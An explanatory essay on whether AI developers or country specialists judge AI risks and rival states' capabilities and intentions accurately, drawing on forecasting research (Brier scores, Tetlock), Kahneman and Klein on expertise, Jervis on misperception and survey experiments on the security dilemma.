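# Whether expertise in AI or in a foreign country gives accurate judgement of AI risks and rival states

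## What is being asked, and how accuracy is measured

Governments draw on two kinds of expert when they make policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers, researchers and executives who build AI systems advise on what those systems can do and how dangerous they may become. They have technical expertise, a working knowledge of how a class of systems behaves and what goes into making one. Country specialists advise on what a foreign government can do and what it wants. They are intelligence analysts, diplomats and scholars with long study or experience of the state, its language and its politics. How much either group knows is a separate question from how well it judges a danger. Most of the research on the second question comes from outside AI.

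Both kinds of advice now reach the top of government. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI models, warned the United Nations Security Council about the dangers of AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. In October President Trump set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who usually deals with foreign threats. At its first meeting, the task force decided to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the council's first thirteen members, who include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and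 Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. All but one are technology executives, according to Scientific American's *There’s a glaring hole in the president’s new science and tech council*.

The US government employs its own evaluators at a small centre in the Commerce Department. In November 2026, Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Because so little independent testing is public, outsiders have to rely a good deal on what AI developers say about their own systems.

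### Four objects of judgement

An expert may have to judge any of four things: how a system works, what harm it will do, what a rival state can do, and what that state intends. People often combine these questions in one sentence, although answering each requires different facts.

An engineer can test a guess about how a system works by running a model many times and changing one thing, and can learn the same day that the guess was wrong. Whether the system causes harm depends on many other people too. After the task force met six AI companies in December 2026, the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A mathematician can say whether a new method breaks a cipher, but whether the break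 is a widespread threat depends on who uses the cipher, how fast they can replace it, and who would attack them in the meantime. The mathematician has no special knowledge of most of these things. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that AI could endanger humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", a condition that concerns companies and governments as much as models.

What a rival can do is also partly a technical question. When Trump told the UN General Assembly "We're leading now over China by a lot", he made a claim about capability. Someone who trains AI models knows to compare each side's chips, staff and the test results of its best systems. But the rival may hide some of this information, and then even an expert can't make the full comparison.

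Judging a rival state's intentions is even further from engineering. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, argued in October against a broad slowdown of AI development because America's adversaries might well continue anyway, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported. Whether he is right depends on what leaders in Beijing fear, how they would interpret an American pause, and whether they would believe in it. Knowledge of neural networks doesn't help answer these questions. A country specialist seems better placed to answer them, but that also needs checking, since a person can read a government's language and know its factions and still be wrong about its next decision.

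Clinical trials show that expertise in one subject may not carry over to a closely related one. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared trial leaders' predictions for their own trials with the results. On average, they gave a 79% chance that a trial would recruit the patients it needed, but 43% of trials did. They gave a 72% chance of closing on time, but 13% did. Recruitment and timetables depend on patients, hospitals and paperwork, and expertise in the treatment evidently wasn't enough to predict them accurately.

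### Scoring a forecast

Measuring how wrong the trial leaders were, or comparing them with anyone else, requires a few terms. The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen in general. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance each, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

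The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. In the form that Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied to Canadian intelligence reports, it reads:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Somebody who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for claiming no knowledge.

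Published figures do not all use this scale. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, counting both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large for yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes the newer Brier Index, on which higher scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always forecasting 50% scores 50%.

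Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but announces f. Her expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so she does best by announcing what she believes. The score also penalizes overconfidence. A forecaster who always says 90% averages 0.09 if she is right nine times in ten, but 0.25 if she is right seven times in ten. If she is right less often than seven times in ten, she would score better by always saying 50%, which averages 0.25.

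One number can hide two quite different kinds of error, which is why researchers split it up:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty here is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and it measures how hard the questions were before any forecast was made. In Brier's own illustration it rained on three occasions out of ten, so uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 30% every time has perfect calibration, no discrimination, and a score of 0.21. A second forecaster who says 70% on the three wet occasions and 50% on the seven dry ones separates wet from dry perfectly, but her numbers are far too high on average, and she scores 0.20. Despite having almost the same score, she is much more useful, because anyone who notices her habit can correct for it, while the first forecaster's constant 30% gives no information about any particular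 day.

The trial leaders were closer to the second type, at least when predicting whether a trial would meet its main scientific goal. They scored 0.77 on a common index of discrimination, where 0.5 means none and 1 means perfect, so they had some sense of which trials were promising. But their average Brier score on the same question was 0.25, no better than saying 50% for every trial. They did worse on recruitment (0.38) and closing dates (0.52), where a rule that gave every trial the base rate would have scored 0.26 and 0.14.

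### Why judgements of rivals resist scoring

The accuracy of judgements about rival states is hard to measure. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. He may have judged badly or had bad luck, and only a long run of such forecasts could tell the two apart. Weather forecasters have such a record because they make thousands of predictions and see the result within a day. With rival states, the important events are too rare to build one, officials seldom state a probability, and governments often classify the judgements that matter most.

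Rarity also makes the Brier score a poor guide. In a century with one great war, an analyst who says 0% every year scores 0.01. A colleague who says 10% in each of the ninety-nine peaceful years and 90% in the year of the war also scores 0.01. No government would consider the two equally good. Tetlock and Mellers, who ran large forecasting tournaments, make the same complaint in *Judging political judgment* (2014). They write that the Brier score treats a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equal errors, while the people who receive warnings do not. They add that scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, just as a good record of forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom varies, is little evidence of how the same forecaster would do in St. Louis.

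Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track their own accuracy and therefore do not know it. The Canadian unit that Mandel and Barnes studied was unusual in attaching numbers to its forecasts. Even so, roughly 16% of its forecasts relied on words such as "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the numerical ones described an event too loosely to tell whether it had happened. Forecasts about intentions are harder to check than forecasts about capabilities. An outsider may eventually be able to count a country's missiles, but a plan can exist only in a few people's heads, and those people may change it or may not have decided yet.

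Finally, people act on warnings, which can change the outcome used to score them. If an analyst warns of an attack, the government reinforces the border and no attack comes, the forecast looks like a false alarm, even though it may have prevented the attack. Acting on a mistaken warning can also make it come true. A government that wrongly believes a rival is arming may arm itself, and the rival may then do the same, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Warnings about AI raise the same problem. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe. If a company does so and no disaster follows, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay prevented one or the system was never dangerous.

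Near misses also make accuracy hard to judge. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea before a given date. If the date passes without a fatal clash, forecasters who said "unlikely" score well. But if the two navies spent the year in dangerous standoffs, a forecaster who gave a higher probability can fairly reply that a clash almost happened, or that it has not happened yet, although any forecaster who was simply wrong could say the same.

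### Ignorance, bias and interest

A wrong claim about a danger can come from ignorance, bias or interest, and the remedies differ. Ignorance is a lack of relevant facts. An AI engineer who has never read a Chinese policy document is ignorant about Chinese policy, and reading or talking to a well-informed colleague may fix that.

Bias is a consistent skew in how a person weighs the facts they have. Friedman found that national security officials could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but were so overconfident that most would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. More facts alone will not correct this overconfidence. He also found that the officials tended to believe whatever proposition a question put forward, and he suggests that this tendency may have worsened an error in 2002, when American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build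 centrifuges for enriching uranium. The idea was plausible, but some evidence suggested that the tubes were for ordinary rockets, which turned out to be correct. An analyst asked to estimate the chance that a nuclear programme exists will more easily find reasons to believe it does than an analyst who must divide 100% among centrifuges, rockets and all other explanations.

Interest is a stake in being believed. A person with such a stake may know the truth and say something else, or her interest may bias her into believing what suits her. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, urged governments at the same Security Council meeting not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He argued that the race results from the companies' own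 choices. They understand their own race, so his objection concerns what they gain from the claim. Officials have stakes too. Staff at the Commerce Department's evaluation centre now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and critics quoted in the Independent en Español account fear that somebody could alter or suppress the staff's findings to please the industry.

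Having a stake in a claim does not make it false. Amodei and Bengio both described AI as dangerous, and only Amodei runs a company that sells it. It is also unclear whether such warnings help or hurt a company, since they may invite regulation and also advertise a powerful product. The pattern of errors can help distinguish ignorance, bias and interest. Errors from ignorance should shrink as people learn. Errors from bias should persist in an anonymous survey where the answer has no consequences for the respondent, and errors from interest should appear as differences between what a person says in public and in private. Real cases can still be hard to classify. The trial leaders' forecasts, for example, could have come from hopefulness, the need to keep a trial funded, or both.

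### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by training a randomly chosen half of a group, but the subjects have little at stake when they answer. Scored forecasts come closest to measuring accuracy directly, but they mostly cover events that resolve within months, so they are only indirect evidence about judgement of wars or of AI systems that do not yet exist. Archives let historians compare what advisers wrote in secret with what the other side was planning. This is the best available check on judgements of intention, and often the only way to tell whether a wrong judgement came from an adviser's interests or from an honest mistake. But historians tend to study disasters, which alone cannot show how often advisers were right.

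Surveys of AI specialists show what they believe and how much they disagree, but not who is right, although if two large groups give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. Tests of AI systems and accidents involving them quickly show whether developers' expectations were correct, but mostly expectations about how a system behaves. Whether that behaviour would lead to harm in the world needs further argument. When Americans and Chinese make claims about each other's AI capabilities, later product releases and company records can confirm or refute them within a year or two, but claims about intentions may be impossible to check until the other government opens its files.

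## Why knowledge can fail to improve judgement: theory and experiments

Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust experts. One group, which included Gary Klein, studied firefighters and chess masters and admired their judgement. Another, which included Daniel Kahneman, compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas and became sceptical. Kahneman and Klein spent several years working out where they differed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that, to their surprise, they mostly agreed.

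### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Herbert Simon defined intuition as recognition: something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers later drew out the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

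Skill of this kind requires an environment with cues that reliably predict what happens next, and long practice with feedback quick and clear enough for a person to learn those cues. Poker meets both conditions even though good players lose many hands, because better bets win more money over time. Neither condition concerns how much a person knows, so somebody can study a subject for thirty years, learn a great deal that is true, and gain no skill at predicting it, because the subject has no usable cues or the results come too late to learn from.

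Confidence is a poor guide to skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. He remained sure even after results from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible value. He and Klein explain that people's confidence depends more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is. Several weak reports that repeat one another can therefore feel convincing, which is a particular hazard for an intelligence analyst whose reports may all come from one informant.

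Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained much of the old disagreement about experts by the tasks they were doing. Researchers who found experts impressive had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the object of study stays the same, while those who found them unimpressive had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where the expert predicts behaviour. He found real expertise among, for example, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable, where they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and where the thing they judged did not change as they watched it.

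Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of his lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. Other people find it hard to tell where a professional's skill stops, and often the professional does too, so a government that picks advisers by reputation may not find out. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, therefore include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, while other researchers rely on credentials or the opinion of colleagues.

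These conditions hold to different degrees in three tasks that governments care about. The first is debugging an AI model. An engineer can test each guess the same day, so she may work through hundreds of failed training runs in a few years. Her intuitions about what went wrong deserve some trust, at least for models like those she has worked on. A much larger model may fail in ways she has never seen, just as experienced firefighters may be unprepared for a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding.

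Suppose a legislator asks her whether the same model will put translators out of work. The answer will come only once, years later, and will depend on wages, laws and what other companies do. Her daily work has given her no practice at such forecasts. Her success at debugging may still make her more confident, and Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who apply knowledge from a task they have mastered to one they have not. Klein, however, had found that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence. He and Kahneman suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach people where their competence ends. An AI engineer faces few consequences for a wrong forecast about employment in ten years' time, so she would probably not learn the same restraint on that subject.

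Reading a foreign leadership falls between the two. A specialist who has followed a ruling party's newspapers for twenty years may notice at once that a slogan has changed or a name has disappeared, and may learn within weeks whether it meant a demotion. She has had practice at that, but she may have had none at judging whether the same leaders would fight over an island, because she may never have seen them face the choice. Kahneman and Klein describe intelligence analysts in a similar position, with ample feedback on some short-term judgements but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term failures.

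The two authors go further about long-range political forecasts, saying that, to a good approximation, the environment has no validity. That seems too strong as a general rule about foreign governments. They also accept that formulas can find weak regularities where people cannot. They cite a review of 136 comparisons in which formulas clearly beat human judges in 63 cases, did about equally well in 65 and lost in 8. They attribute much of the advantage to consistency, because a formula always applies a weak cue in the same way, while a person given the same case twice often reaches different conclusions.

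Some environments are worse than unpredictable because people learn the wrong lessons from them. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease and his hunches seemed correct. Similarly, an adviser who persuades a government to treat a neutral neighbour as an enemy may make that neighbour hostile, and so seem to have been right.

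### Why rivals are misread

Poor feedback can keep an adviser from learning, but advisers and leaders also often misread the evidence they do have. To explain this, the American political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers fit incoming information into the beliefs they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident in those beliefs. He developed the argument in the book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

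Part of his evidence came from an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. Once someone had found partial confirmation for a wrong guess, it could become almost impossible to change their mind.

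Jervis did not regard this as stupidity, because nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and a scientist who gave up a good theory at every odd reading would get nowhere. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, decided that this was unreasonable, and crossed out the observation, so he missed discovering the planet Neptune. But most odd readings are mistakes, so Jervis warned against condemning Lalande too quickly.

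Evidence about a state's intentions is less reliable than evidence about stars, because the state may be trying to deceive. Jervis compares interpreting it to looking with one eye at a ball of unknown size, when a nearby golf ball and a distant basketball can look the same. He adds that the evidence available at the time may support the view that turns out wrong at least as strongly as the right one. Jervis argues that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler in the 1930s, and Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong, both interpreted each ambiguous German move to fit what they already believed. If Jervis is right, Churchill's success is evidence that he had the better belief, but it is weak evidence that he was better at interpreting Germany's actions.

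Jervis thought that people more often hold on to a belief for too long than drop it too early. Deep knowledge of a country helps specialists notice facts that don't fit their beliefs and that a newcomer would miss. But it also gives them more ways to explain those facts away, and it tends to bring confidence, which according to Jervis strengthens the influence of existing beliefs. His theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

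Jervis also described errors people make about rivals in particular. They see another state as more unified and deliberate than it is. From abroad, a ministry's blunder, a local commander's initiative and a quarrel between two agencies can all look like moves in one plan. People also exaggerate their own importance in the rival's thinking, so a budget decision the rival made to please a domestic faction looks like a message to them. And they find it hard to believe that anyone could be afraid of them. They know they mean no harm, and after months of work on a policy, they assume its purpose is as clear to everyone else as it is to them. He expected decision-makers generally to see other states as more hostile than they were, though Chamberlain's Britain is an obvious exception.

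*Mirror imaging* is the assumption that a rival thinks and chooses as one would oneself. It can cause false alarm as easily as false comfort. An official who would never risk a war for prestige may conclude that a foreign leader won't either, and an engineer who would race to build a powerful system may assume that a foreign government is racing. A country specialist should have an advantage, because correcting the assumption requires factual knowledge of how the other side reasons. According to Abbe's (2026) monograph on how Americans perceive China, American observers tend towards egocentric bias, inferring the other side's outlook from their own, while Chinese observers tend towards adversarial perceptions. Abbe regards taking the other's perspective as necessary, but warns that it can amplify a conflict instead of resolving it.

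Two states can fall into the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, when each believes its own harmlessness is obvious. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) explains that new weapons, military alerts and new alliances can all set off the dilemma, which leaves both sides more hostile and no better protected. Each state may count the other's missiles correctly but misjudge what they are for. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the problem eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking.

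Whether a rival state is greedy or insecure matters because the remedies conflict. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's forces and communicating resolve. If the rival is insecure, the same measures may confirm its fears. Jervis noticed in 1968 that Americans who favoured deterring the Soviet Union and Americans who feared a spiral of mutual alarm disagreed much more about what Moscow wanted than about how the world works. He never settled that question for himself, though few people had studied it for longer. He later wrote in *Psychology and Security* that he had given different answers over the years on whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, and he wondered whether partisanship as a young Democrat had shaped his early opinions.

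### A better reader of the evidence can end further from the truth

A numerical example illustrates Jervis's point about Churchill and Chamberlain. Suppose a country is suspected of running a secret weapons programme but has none. A specialist on the country remembers that its government has hidden things before, and so starts out 70% sure that the programme exists. A generalist starts at 10%, because few such suspicions turn out to be true. Both then see the same evidence, perhaps an inspection that finds nothing.

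Bayes' rule says how far each should move. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a programme exists ÷ chance of the evidence if none exists)

The specialist understands the evidence well and sees that it is five times as likely if there is no programme as if there is one. She divides her prior odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, by five and gets 0.47, which is a probability of 0.47/1.47, or about 32%. The generalist understands the evidence less well and treats it as only twice as likely if there is no programme. His odds fall from 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, to 0.056, which is a probability of about 5%.

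Her forecast moved 38 percentage points in the right direction and his moved 5, but hers is still much further from the truth. Her Brier score is 0.10 and his is 0.003, where lower is better. Anyone judging them by this forecast alone would conclude that she knew less about the country.

More evidence would eventually put her ahead. The table assumes that each new piece is independent of the earlier ones and that both people keep interpreting the evidence as they did the first piece.

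| Pieces of evidence seen | Specialist's probability | Generalist's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 31.8% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

She overtakes him at the fourth piece of evidence. An engineer debugging a model can run four independent tests in an afternoon, so a bad first guess does little harm. But someone judging a hidden foreign programme may wait years for a second piece of evidence, and it may come from the same source as the first.

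If the programme existed and the evidence pointed equally strongly towards it, the specialist would be closer to the truth, because her estimate would rise to 92% and the generalist's only to 18%. A high starting estimate is reasonable if the base rate or facts about this particular country justify it, but a specialist who has spent her career on one deceptive government may have little sense of how often such suspicions prove right elsewhere. A sensible approach is to combine the generalist's starting estimate of 10% with the specialist's reading of the evidence, which gives about 2% in the original example. This only works if the specialist reports the strength of the evidence separately from her conclusion.

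The calculation also assumes that she reads the evidence correctly despite her initial belief. Jervis would expect that belief to affect her reading. To someone already convinced that the programme exists, an empty building can look like good concealment. If she decides that an empty building is equally likely whether or not the programme exists, she stays at 70% after the inspection.

### How much agreement among experts adds

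A government that distrusts one specialist can ask ten. Whether this helps depends on how far they make the same mistakes.

Let each expert's estimate equal the truth plus an error. Assume that the errors average zero over many questions, that each expert's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's mistake is no guide to another's, and 1 means that they always make the same mistake. When n experts are averaged, the variance of the sum contains n terms for the experts' own errors and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

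(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ten experts' errors are uncorrelated, the error variance of the panel's average is σ²/10, a tenth of one expert's. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance is σ²(0.6 + 0.04), or 64% of one expert's. A typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only a fifth. Adding experts soon stops helping, because the variance can never drop below 60% of one expert's. Two experts with uncorrelated errors would bring it down to 50%, which is lower than any number of experts with a correlation of 0.6 could reach.

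The formula covers only errors that cancel out over time. If all ten experts rate a danger 20 percentage points too high on average, their average is also 20 points too high. Averaging does remove each person's own inconsistency, which is considerable. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. The models almost always diagnosed new cases more accurately than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because they applied each clinician's own rule consistently.

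Specialists on one country can share errors for many reasons. They read the same documents, often trained under the same teachers, and learned from the same few crises. Career pressure may also push them toward the same views. For *Under Pressure*, a draft paper, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 members of Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500 foreign policy and national security professionals about China. They found diverse opinions and no rigid consensus. But many participants perceived "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of survey respondents reported professional pressure.

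If specialists on a panel voice more similar opinions than they privately hold, an official who counts how many of them support a view will overestimate its independent support. Asking for written estimates before the discussion would reveal some of the hidden disagreement, but it would not correct errors that the specialists share because they all rely on the same documents.

### Experiments on rivalry, groups and elites

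Several researchers have looked for these mechanisms in survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups slightly different questions or instructions and compare the answers. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports the most direct test of the security dilemma, a pair of matching experiments in which the Chinese and American publics each responded to the other country. Both publics showed the pattern the theory predicts, and it was stronger among Chinese respondents.

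Some respondents were also asked to take the other country's perspective, which scholars had often recommended as a cure. Doing so changed their policy preferences, but often towards escalation. The direction depended on what they already believed about the other side. This fits Jervis's account, because a person who thinks the rival is aggressive will imagine an aggressor's point of view.

Other attempts to weaken the effect have also had little success. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that theorists expect to calm such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side fears the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. Casler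 and Groves had somewhat more success using empathy to build support for cooperation. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, they surveyed 6,292 people over three waves and found that asking them to imagine themselves in another state's position modestly raised support for international agreements, but only among people with weak party attachments.

These experiments all measure what people prefer or fear, so they can't show whether anyone understood the rival correctly. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) did test accuracy, though not about a foreign rival. In a US experiment with 839 people, half rated how far climate change or illegal immigration threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. On average, the guesses were better than chance, but only because of guessers who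 also thought the issue dangerous. Those who didn't share the worry guessed within the range of real answers less often than random guessing would. Their misses were closer to that range than random misses, so they were evidently trying but misunderstood how worried people saw the threat. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly help.

The participants were Americans guessing about other Americans, without secrecy or deception. Foreign governments are presumably harder to read, though a country specialist has far more evidence to use than a survey respondent with a few minutes. The result still casts some doubt on the advice to see things from the rival's side, because the two sides in a security dilemma disagree about what is dangerous, and the participants guessed badly when there was that kind of disagreement.

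Foreign policy is usually made in groups, but colleagues don't necessarily correct each other's biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) used three large group experiments to test three tendencies that can make people more hawkish: thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it, assuming that harm was deliberate, and taking bigger gambles to avoid a loss. Groups showed these biases as much as individuals did. Neither giving the group a leader nor letting members decide as equals made a significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more prone to disagreement.

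A later experiment suggests that working in groups may even make people less responsive to new information. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, 2025) asked individuals and groups to judge how determined an adversary was, then gave them new information. The groups began with significantly higher estimates and changed them less. In the worked example above, such a group would start with a higher probability and change it less after the inspection.

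Ordinary citizens answered most of these surveys, so one could object that professionals would do better. The best evidence on this is Kertzer's (2022) *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, along with 12 waves of opinion surveys covering 43 years. Kertzer concludes that political scientists have overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. He attributes many of the gaps in their attitudes to the make-up of the groups, not to elites' knowledge of foreign affairs. However, the experiments compare how people respond to a treatment, and two groups can respond alike but differ in how often they are right.

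Two other studies get closer to professional judgement. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, asked members of the Israeli parliament how credible they found various signals of a state's determination. The answers varied with the members' general outlook on foreign policy, but military or political experience did not explain the differences. Kertzer and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, measured accuracy directly by comparing what 4,852 American foreign policy elites believed about public opinion with what 13,687 members of the American public said. Across 24 questions between 2004 and 2024, elites consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was. They erred mostly by stereotyping the public and much less by projecting their own views onto it, so a warning against mirror imaging would not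 have fixed the mistake.

Survey experiments have limits that better sampling won't remove. Respondents have little at stake, and they answer about imagined crises. The imagined setting may matter less than expected. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) found that making a scenario openly hypothetical did not substantively change the results. It also found that adding context weakened the effects of the treatments, and real decisions come with a great deal of context. There is some evidence that advisers' dispositions affect policy outside experiments. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, 2024) examined 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and found that conflictual choices became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, whatever the president's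 own leanings.

The largest gap in the experimental evidence concerns specialists. Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years learning Chinese and following the Communist Party's internal politics, as they can assign them to read a paragraph about China's fears. People who choose to become specialists also differ from those who don't in many other ways. Parliamentarians and foreign policy elites are poor substitutes for specialists, because most have never studied any one rival in depth.

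## Scored forecasts by country specialists, intelligence analysts and officials

A more direct test of specialists is to ask them and outsiders the same questions, wait for the outcomes and score both groups. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began such tests in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union, and continued them for about twenty years. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the British politician Michael Gove cited the book during the Brexit debate as a reason to doubt experts.

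### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They included journalists, foreign policy specialists, economists and intelligence analysts. They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, according to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked them, for example, whether apartheid in South Africa would end peacefully and whether Quebec would secede from Canada. He usually offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Participants divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed.

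This format probably explains why writers give two very different totals for the number of forecasts. An article quoted on the blog ayjay (2010) gives 82,361 predictions, while You On AI Encyclopedia's *Expert Political Judgment* gives 28,000. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, so the larger figure seems to count every probability and the smaller one every question each participant answered. The smaller figure better reflects the amount of evidence, because a participant's ratings of two of the three outcomes determine the third.

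The participants were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% sure something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Forecasts like these score no better than answering 50% every time. Collins reports that neither years of experience nor working in their own field made the participants' forecasts more accurate, and that expertise raised confidence more than accuracy. The experts were less accurate than simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue, and far less accurate than more elaborate statistical models.

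Many people have read the book as showing that experts predict no better than chance, a reading that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They say that specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Waging Nonviolence (2016), by contrast, reports that most political predictions were "usually no better than chance" and attributes to Tetlock the remark that the average expert was about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Collins points out that undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts. Some knowledge of politics therefore helped a good deal, but specialising in the country or subject added little.

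The "chimpanzee" was also harder to beat than it sounds, because it gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third and so could never be overconfident. If the squared errors for the three outcomes are added together, this rule scores 0.67 on every question, and lower is better. An expert who knows a great deal can still do worse if she is overconfident. Suppose she picks the right outcome 60% of the time but always puts 90% on her choice and 5% on each alternative. She scores 0.015 when she is right and 1.715 when she is wrong, for an average of about 0.70, slightly worse than the rule. If she put 60% on her choice and 20% on each alternative, she would average 0.56, much better than the rule.

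The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were hard and that their fixed answers helped random guessing, because they left out absurd options. Experts might have looked better if some questions had been easy for anyone who knew the subject. His objection is weaker against the comparison of experts with simple extrapolation, because the extrapolation rules were scored on the same questions.

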